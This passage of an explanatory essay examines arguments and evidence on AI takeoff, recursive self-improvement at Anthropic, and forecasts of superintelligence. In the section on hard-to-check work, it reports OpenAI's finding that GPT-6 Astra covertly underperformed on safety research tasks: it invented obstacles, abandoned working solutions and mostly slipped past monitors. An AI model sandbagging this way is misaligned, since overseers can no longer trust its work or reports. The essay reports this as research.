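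The argument would apply best to AI systems that were all much alike. Even a few independent minds could then be valuable, as the example of a million similar copies shows. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise think that people and machines together could maintain a wider range of ideas and methods than either could alone, because their biases differ.

But its force would fade as machines pulled ahead. In Henrich's model, if a typical human attempt falls short of a typical AI attempt by three times β, it takes about 20 people to match one AI agent's contribution to finding a new best version. If the gap is seven times β, it takes about 1,100. People would contribute more if their ideas varied more widely, as Levy has in mind, but a wide enough gap would cancel that advantage. Levy partly accepts this. He cites evidence that even ignorant dissent can improve a group's decisions, but says that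 people would be more useful if they did not fall too far behind.

He hopes they could keep up by learning from the machines, because cultural innovations tend to spread even between hostile groups. Go offers some support. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Besides copying the program, players developed moves unlike those of either earlier humans or AlphaGo. Despite these gains, people did not catch up with the machines, since the program the researchers used to measure the improvement still played better than any human.

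The society-of-thought findings also count against Levy, since they suggest that one model can produce useful disagreement on its own. Developers could get more variety by training models on different data or with different goals. Valuing human diversity also doesn't require valuing every human, since a small number of people, or a large archive of human writing, might provide enough of it. Levy acknowledges that AI systems might find a better way to simulate diversity, and he does not claim to have shown that the outcome would be good. His argument identifies one motive AI systems might have to cooperate, but anyone worried about their behaviour would need much firmer protection.

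### What the human leap implies

Humans went from living much like other apes to dominating the planet within a few million years, and most of the change came near the end. People who expect a sudden jump in AI capability often cite this history. They argue that evolution built brains slowly, and those brains then gained abilities far faster than evolution had supplied them. Training might likewise produce an AI that suddenly starts improving much faster than its developers could improve it. Such a jump is known as a "sharp left turn".

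Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an influential reply in 2018, which Ngo quotes at length. Christiano argues that evolution was not optimizing for the ability to accumulate culture. A chimpanzee's success depends mostly on other things, and an individual gains little by passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group would eventually gain a lot. Natural selection also does not act on future benefits. A fairly simple change could therefore have made chimpanzees much better at culture long before natural selection favoured it. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more steadily.

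Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the speed of the human change to culture. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry information forward. Pope estimates that a brain makes about two learning updates a second, or some 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one update per generation. When people began to pass on knowledge through culture, some of what they learned survived them. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it did, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The change therefore did not require a sudden improvement in human brains.

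The figure of 100,000 is a rough guess, since nobody knows how much knowledge people pass on, or how one update in a brain compares with one step of evolution. If the fraction passed on were a thousand times smaller, culture would be about 120 times as fast. That would still be a dramatic change, so Pope's explanation does not depend on the exact number.

He argues that AI development has no comparable waste, so AI systems in effect already have the benefit that caused the human leap. Developers put most of their compute into training one large model, rather than billions of small ones whose learning is thrown away. They can even use small experiments to adjust a large model's training in advance. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as much compute. Each new model also gets far more compute than the last, so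 reusing all the compute from earlier models would help much less than culture helped humans.

Critics have replied that this account of human history is too simple. Many animals pass on information without genes, as when the young imitate their parents or beavers inherit dams. If transmitting learning were enough, other species should have advanced as humans did. The decisive change may have been symbolic language, or a culture that became able to evolve for itself. One answer is that imitation gives each generation of animals the same fixed advantage, whereas human knowledge keeps growing. But that doesn't explain why only humans crossed the threshold, and without knowing the reason, it is hard to be sure that AI systems have already crossed it.

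Ngo considers three possible explanations for chimpanzees' lack of advanced culture and gives a rough probability that each is the main one. Advanced culture might not be useful to them until their other abilities improve (40%), natural selection might not have favoured it directly (45%), or it might be too complex for them to develop (15%). Only the second fits Christiano's argument. The other two suggest that a new ability can become valuable or achievable quite suddenly once a mind is good enough in other ways, which could happen to AI even if developers were always aiming at usefulness. It could happen through better copying, for example, since a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% doubles the life of a skill.

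Ngo also doubted that developers would notice every simple, powerful improvement. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. He gave only a 30% chance that people would continually pursue all such improvements. Still, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he considered the whole argument speculative. He added that even Christiano's steady version of takeoff is much faster than most people outside the debate expect.

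Another weakness in Pope's comparison is that AI systems can use culture more easily than they can add to it. A model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, so if an agent spends hours working something out, the result won't help the next agent unless someone saves it or trains on it. Developers recover some of this learning by giving agents memory and training new models on successful attempts, but some is still lost. An AI population that could reliably test, store and share everything its members discovered might progress noticeably faster. The gain would probably be far smaller than Pope's 100,000-fold increase, because today's systems start with most of written human knowledge, while the first humans with culture started with almost nothing.

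Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, focuses on this ability to keep learning without fresh human data, which he calls autonomous learning. He thinks human evolution is a poor analogy for the development of advanced AI. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes his alternative, an imaginary designer who sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. On this view, the important factor is how long a system keeps learning without close supervision. Developers could let an AI culture learn this way even if nothing in its training resembled evolution, for example by letting agents build on one another's work faster than people could check it.

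Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, and he describes two ways it might happen. AI could do more and more of the research on AI capabilities, or it could collect new data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists do. Either way, AI systems would be improving how later systems learn or what they learn from. He expects both routes to cause a smaller jump than culture did in humans and to leave more opportunity for testing along the way. He thinks progress through AI research would speed up sharply around when AI systems contribute more to it than people do.

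## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

By one measure, AI systems at Anthropic already do more of the work than people. The company, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Since people now write less than a fifth of the code, it is tempting to conclude that Anthropic is making progress five times as fast. But that confuses four different things:

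1. the share of the work that AI does;
2. the speed-up of a task, such as writing a program;
3. the speed-up of overall progress, meaning how quickly AI systems get better;
4. a speed-up that feeds itself, in which each better system speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating.

Suppose a team at an AI company takes 100 days to finish a research project, 30 of them spent writing code. The team then has AI write 80% of the code, and directing and checking the AI takes a third as long as writing that code did. The team now spends 6 days writing the remaining code and 8 days directing and checking the AI, so coding takes 14 days instead of 30. The other 70 days of work are unchanged, so the project takes 84 days and research is only 1.19 times as fast. If half of the company's progress comes from buying more compute, and that half continues at the same rate, overall progress speeds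 up by about 10%. We can't tell from these numbers whether the speed-up will grow.

Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would take 70 days. The share of code written by AI can also understate its contribution, because a system that wrote no code but chose much better experiments could double the pace of research.

Anthropic's 80% figure is good evidence of recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense. But Cunningham and colleagues note in their analysis for METR that other writers reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. The 80% figure is almost no evidence of feedback that strong.

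### The share of work that AI does

Approved code is code that has passed review and been added to the company's software. Counting it gives routine code as much weight as a clever change to how a model learns. Anthropic has also published a more direct measure of research, the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

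That is a remarkable change in five months, but its effect on speed could be modest. If the 26% is a share of working time, and AI did all of that work instantly, the rest would take 74% as long as the whole did before, and research would go 1.35 times as fast. The share also can't keep growing at the same rate, because it rose 26-fold between March and August and can rise less than fourfold from there before it reaches 100%.

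The total amount of code a company produces is not a much better guide. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considered what happens if other work holds research back. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instant, they could complete at most twice as many projects, and so produce at most twice as much code. If a company's code output rises by much more than that, its staff must be using code in place of other work, or producing code they would not have thought worth writing before. For example, they might test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.

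OpenAI has also described how its researchers use coding agents, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) comments that this way of working took off there in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit from looking advanced, but there is little reason to doubt that AI now does a large share of their work.

### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. METR runs each AI agent six times on every task, checks for runs that scored well by cheating, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success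 from a task's length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. If the curve gave an agent an 80% chance on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on four-hour tasks, its time horizon would be two hours.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, because the old set gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

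A 27-hour time horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that a computer can't score. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who start with no knowledge of the project, so someone who already knew it might finish much sooner. AI agents also do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test does.

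A 50% chance of success is also less useful than it sounds if nobody can tell which half of the work is good. An agent can try again when a computer can check its answer, but retrying helps only with some tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts, it would finish only about two-thirds of these tasks.

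These limits make it hard to say what time horizon an AI system would need to take over research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to base its model partly on the time horizon at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls this a huge weakness, because it is unclear what that horizon is or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now prefers to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

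Progress has accelerated, with the doubling time now shorter than the roughly seven months that METR's first paper on the measure, in March 2025, estimated for the period since 2019. But time horizons do not show the cause. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capabilities, apparently because developers had begun to train reasoning models, which could have arrived without help from AI in research. The three measures are also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it.

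### How much faster developers work

Developers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

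A newer study by METR (2026) instead found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, meaning that tasks took 4% to 17% less time. METR thinks these figures are too low. Developers who expect AI to help them a lot are less willing to join a study that will sometimes forbid it, which can bias the results substantially. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI makes five of them three times as fast and has no effect on the other five. AI would cut the total from 10 hours to 6 hours 40 minutes, a speed-up of 1.5 times. If the developer leaves out the five tasks that AI makes faster, the researchers will measure no speed-up.

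The problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people are willing to work without it. Both studies also tested tools much weaker than those of late 2026, and neither took place inside a leading AI company.

The main evidence for work inside those companies is what staff report. Engineers at Anthropic have reported being about four times as productive with AI. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions, and framing that may have affected the answers. METR also cited its own earlier finding that people answer such questions badly. AI very probably makes programming at these companies faster, but nobody has measured by how much. The true speedup is probably larger than the trials found and smaller than staff report.

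### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best evidence about overall progress comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

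METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

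Unreleased models strengthen the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend. Including recent internal releases raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

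The result depends on how METR does the analysis, and other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Readers also can't check much of the evidence. METR had unusually good access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

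Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version that METR read. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

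The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

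### From faster progress to AI's contribution

Faster progress could have other causes, such as more compute or better training methods. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

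Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If progress has become 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which makes progress 1.72 times as fast.

This estimate is only as reliable as the two judgements behind it. If AI caused only half of the increase, its effect would be about 1.45. If AI caused 80% of the increase but the 1.4 for all developers is more accurate for Anthropic, the effect would be about 1.3. With the same 80% share, the effect would be 1.24 at the low end of METR's range (1.3) and 2.6 at the high end (3).

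Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The estimate surprised them, because less than three months earlier the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They took this mainly as a sign that their model had been wrong, though it could also be a reason to doubt the new estimate.

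Lifland and colleagues stress that the figure, if right, describes a much larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. If we again assume that half of a company's progress comes from buying more compute, research would have to go 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Employees would have to speed up by even more than that if their experiments did not speed up too.

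Revenue is a weaker sign of acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, combined growth rises towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up.

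### Work that is hard to check

Most of the evidence for a speed-up comes from tasks with clear answers, but research also depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for such work because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. GPT-6 also fails some research debugging tasks, which require working out why an experiment went wrong.

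These failures seriously weaken the argument that AI can soon do research alone because it has a 27-hour time horizon. They matter less for the claim that AI is speeding up research now, because people can supply the judgement while AI does the programming and runs the experiments. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

An AI system may also be able to do the work but not do it properly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

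OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the drop tended to occur when the model had ethical doubts. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. GPT-6 Astra instead did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

A company that tracked only AI's share of the work would have counted all of this as completed work. The finding suggests that AI could help safety research less than capabilities research, but it does not show that AI fails to speed up capabilities research. On these tasks, the model completed 1.6 times as many items for capabilities research as for safety research.

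Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* objects more broadly that friction will weaken the loop even as AI becomes central to development. It argues that as a company applies more agents and compute to a problem, the agents repeat more of one another's work and more gets lost. The article also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", a version of the argument that ideas get harder to find.

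Everyday use of AI is weak evidence about what happens inside AI companies. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that these companies have stronger, unreleased models and can run them with vastly more compute than the public can. Some people who use AI every day say they see nothing like a research boom, and a reader raised this objection with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that recursive self-improvement could lead to superintelligence. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agrees with the reader. He has long argued that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive, and he thinks it naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work.

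### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that, on the best data available, the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He thinks that real research is harder than benchmarks and that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects AI to progress extremely rapidly compared with other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

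In his September 2026 essay, Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report, published less than six weeks later, is strong evidence against that. It is much weaker evidence against his main claim, because a loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to keep progress accelerating.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes the same distinction. He now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but regards the report as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the loop into three stages:

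| Stage of the loop | What the report changed for Davidson |
|---|---|
| More capable AI does more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More research labour increases total research effort | Slightly stronger, since a shortage of compute has not yet prevented a large speed-up |
| More research effort makes AI more capable | Slightly stronger, since some recent progress came more easily than expected |

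The first and last stages are linked. Someone who doubts that AI caused the recent acceleration needs another explanation, perhaps that research has become more productive. Higher productivity would also make an intelligence explosion more likely, because any effort AI did contribute would achieve more.

The evidence on the middle stage rules out some strong forms of the compute bottleneck, such as those with an elasticity of substitution near zero. In the formula that limits the speed-up to twofold when the elasticity is 0.5, a speed-up of 1.7 requires an elasticity of at least about 0.43. But compute could still become a bottleneck soon afterwards, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version of the objection. He also notes that some better algorithms may appear only when developers train at larger scales. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop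 further acceleration over the next year, though according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

The new figures also allow a rough test of whether the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that, for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research effort by about 15%. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November, an increase of about 42% in six months. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in roughly the 17 months before July, with faster progress towards the end, so they probably gained about eight points in those six months. With a gain of that size, research effort would have had to triple over the same period for the loop to sustain itself.

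If half of progress comes from compute, research effort grew by about 71% rather than 42%, because the speed-up had to come entirely from the other half. That is still far too little to reach the threshold. The loop comes close only if returns to research effort are also 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which lowers the required increase to about 85%. All of these inputs are uncertain, especially the two ends of the six-month comparison.

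On these figures, Naam is probably right that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but it may have been much closer than his five- to tenfold gap implies. The evidence up to November 2026 shows that AI does a large share of the work at Anthropic, and makes it likely that AI is speeding up both individual tasks and the company's overall progress. But one year of faster progress at one company is too short a record to establish that the speed-up feeds itself.

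## From a rapid ratchet to an early date

Even a speed-up too weak to sustain further acceleration can bring human-level AI sooner. If a company keeps making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, work that would have taken ten years takes a little under six. A date for the singularity therefore depends on how much work remains before human-level AI and on what happens after it.

### Adding up a timeline

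The time until superintelligence is the sum of three periods, which match Chalmers's three premises: from now to human-level AI, from there to AI that surpasses the most capable human, and from there to superintelligence. If these last 20, 5 and 5 years, superintelligence is 30 years away. A ratchet ten times as fast would cut the last two periods from ten years in total to one, but superintelligence would still be 21 years away, and even with an instantaneous ratchet it would be 20 years away.

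The wait for human-level AI becomes part of the ratchet once AI speeds up the research that leads to it. Suppose that research would take people ten more years on their own, but AI makes the pace double every year. After *t* years, researchers have done (2<sup>*t*</sup> − 1)/ln 2 years' worth of work at the original pace. This reaches ten when *t* is 2.99, so the research takes about three years instead of ten.

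| Pace of research | Time for 10 years of work | Time for 20 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| Doubles at once, then stays the same | 5 years | 10 years |
| Doubles every two years | 4.3 years | 6.0 years |
| Doubles every year | 3.0 years | 3.9 years |

In the bottom row, doubling the remaining work adds less than a year. Two forecasters who disagree about how hard human-level AI is could therefore give similar dates if they agree that research will keep accelerating. The same feedback also shortens the wait for later advances, since research is already going nearly eight times as fast when human-level AI arrives.

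The weak point is the assumption that the pace will keep doubling. METR's findings cover only Anthropic and amount to roughly one doubling. If the pace doesn't double again, the second row of the table is the better guide.

### Dates people gave before

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What would happen | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Failed |
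| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Failed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI, then a singularity | Around 2030, then 2045 | Open |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI | Better than even odds before 2100 | Open |

Yudkowsky got 2021 by assuming that the computing speeds of the time would keep doubling and working out when they would match an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. The forecast was roughly right about hardware, since by 2021 the fastest supercomputers had passed many estimates of the brain's processing power. Its mistake was to infer ability from computing power, because nobody had software that could use those machines to think like a person.

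Vinge and Kurzweil also relied on hardware trends. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He counted enhanced people and computer networks as possible routes, so his forecast doesn't depend on AI alone. Kurzweil extrapolated the falling price of computation. He put the singularity about fifteen years after human-level AI, so his ratchet is slower than the one in Yudkowsky's halving series, which takes four years.

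Good based his date on judgement and called it more likely than not. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that guess has held up much better than the date. Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle, so he could not use a hardware trend to predict when people would overcome it, which helps explain why his range is so wide.

Solomonoff's forecast is harder to score. His 1985 paper listed six future milestones, from a general theory of problem solving to machines far more capable than any single human. But the best-known figure from his equations, about 11 years to the infinity point, is an interval rather than a date, so a late start would not make it wrong.

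Two failures out of five are a reason for caution, and the three open forecasts don't yet count as successes. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) similarly complains that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on the dates they forecast. However, the older forecasters were mostly looking at least 25 years ahead, based on hardware trends. Many forecasters now look one to four years ahead and extrapolate from what AI systems can do, so if they are wrong, it would have to be for a different reason.

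### The AI Futures Project's two milestones

Some of the earliest current dates come from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could take over all white-collar work.

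In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The Superhuman AI Researcher could be the best AI researcher in the world and still be worse than an average person at many other things, so it does not have to be human-level AI in the general sense. On this view, the ratchet could start before the first of the three waits was over.

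Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date this milestone:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, roughly the skill of choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
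| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume only that recent trends will continue, with no further acceleration from automation. They still give an early date, so the case for an early start doesn't depend on the rest of the ratchet argument. The full model includes the feedback from automation and gives the earliest date. But the date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required AI progress to have been only 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. The histories that met this requirement had slower growth than is usually required in the model to reach 1.7 times by November.

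The group's forecasts have changed a good deal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. That was their most likely year when they published the scenario, but their medians were later. A median can be later than the most likely year when the remaining probability is spread over a long period. If the chance of arrival is 25% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over many later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029.

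*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, preliminary analysis of newer data had raised this to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding (the point when a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines only slightly in August. That month Kokotajlo, whose timeline was the shortest in the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

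METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November change. Changing a forecast in response to strong new evidence is reasonable, but a forecast that one report can move so far could move back if progress at Anthropic slows or the estimate proves too high.

### Other forecasts

Several other people gave dates in 2026. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that matches people in all areas. Dwarkesh Patel published four more forecasts: one from a podcast interview with Paul Christiano (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*), Patel's own from an essay (Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*), and two from a podcast debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

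| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, in Axios (May) | AGI | Around 2030, possibly 2029 |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel (November) | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Patel (November) | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, in the debate hosted by Patel (November) | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
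| Erdil, in the same debate | The same | About 20% before 2029 |

These people are not all predicting the same event. Patel calls his milestone superintelligence, but he means AI as good as the best experts in every field, which would only just mark the end of the second wait and is far from superintelligence in Chalmers's sense. Christiano's milestone is more demanding than Patel's, because he means systems that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Hassabis's date is only for the end of the first wait. He told Axios that AI systems were not yet getting better on their own, and described what was happening as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive.

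Patel's forecast combines an early start with a fast ratchet. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also expects that automating AI research would compress so much progress into one year that AI would overtake experts in every other field soon afterwards. Someone who accepted the first claim but rejected the second would expect superintelligence much later.

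Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their odds was not huge, and that a serious plan is needed even at the lower odds.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He warns that when progress is exponential, small changes in the acceleration can shift the date a lot. In the earlier table, 20 years of remaining work takes about four years if the pace doubles every year and ten if it doubles only once.

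This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues, Patel and Mowshowitz all discuss the same METR report, so an error in it would affect several forecasts at once. Mowshowitz thinks the report should not have surprised anyone who had been listening to Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a fair criticism of the earlier forecasts, but the companies' statements are no more independent.

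### What researchers said in interviews

Most of these forecasters think about the subject for a living. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) sought a wider group. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

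Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which AI gets better at programming, takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole projects alone. A few measured progress along this path by the length of task an AI system can handle, from one or two hours at the time to 40 hours or more. By November 2026, the task lengths METR measured had risen much of the way to 40 hours.

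After that point the predictions diverged. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible, but disagreed about when it would happen and what governments should do about it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were. This may be because company staff see stronger systems earlier. It may also be because the companies attract people who already expect an explosion, and Lambert argues that the competitive culture around them in San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI. The interviews don't show which explanation is right.

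The sample doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe. Only 14% of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on self-improvement, attended relevant workshops, or been recommended by other participants. Researchers who found the topic silly were less likely to be invited and probably less likely to accept. Field and colleagues also gave participants a definition of "intelligence explosion" that combines the claim that each generation comes faster than the last with the claim that capabilities grow exponentially, and a participant could have agreed with only one.

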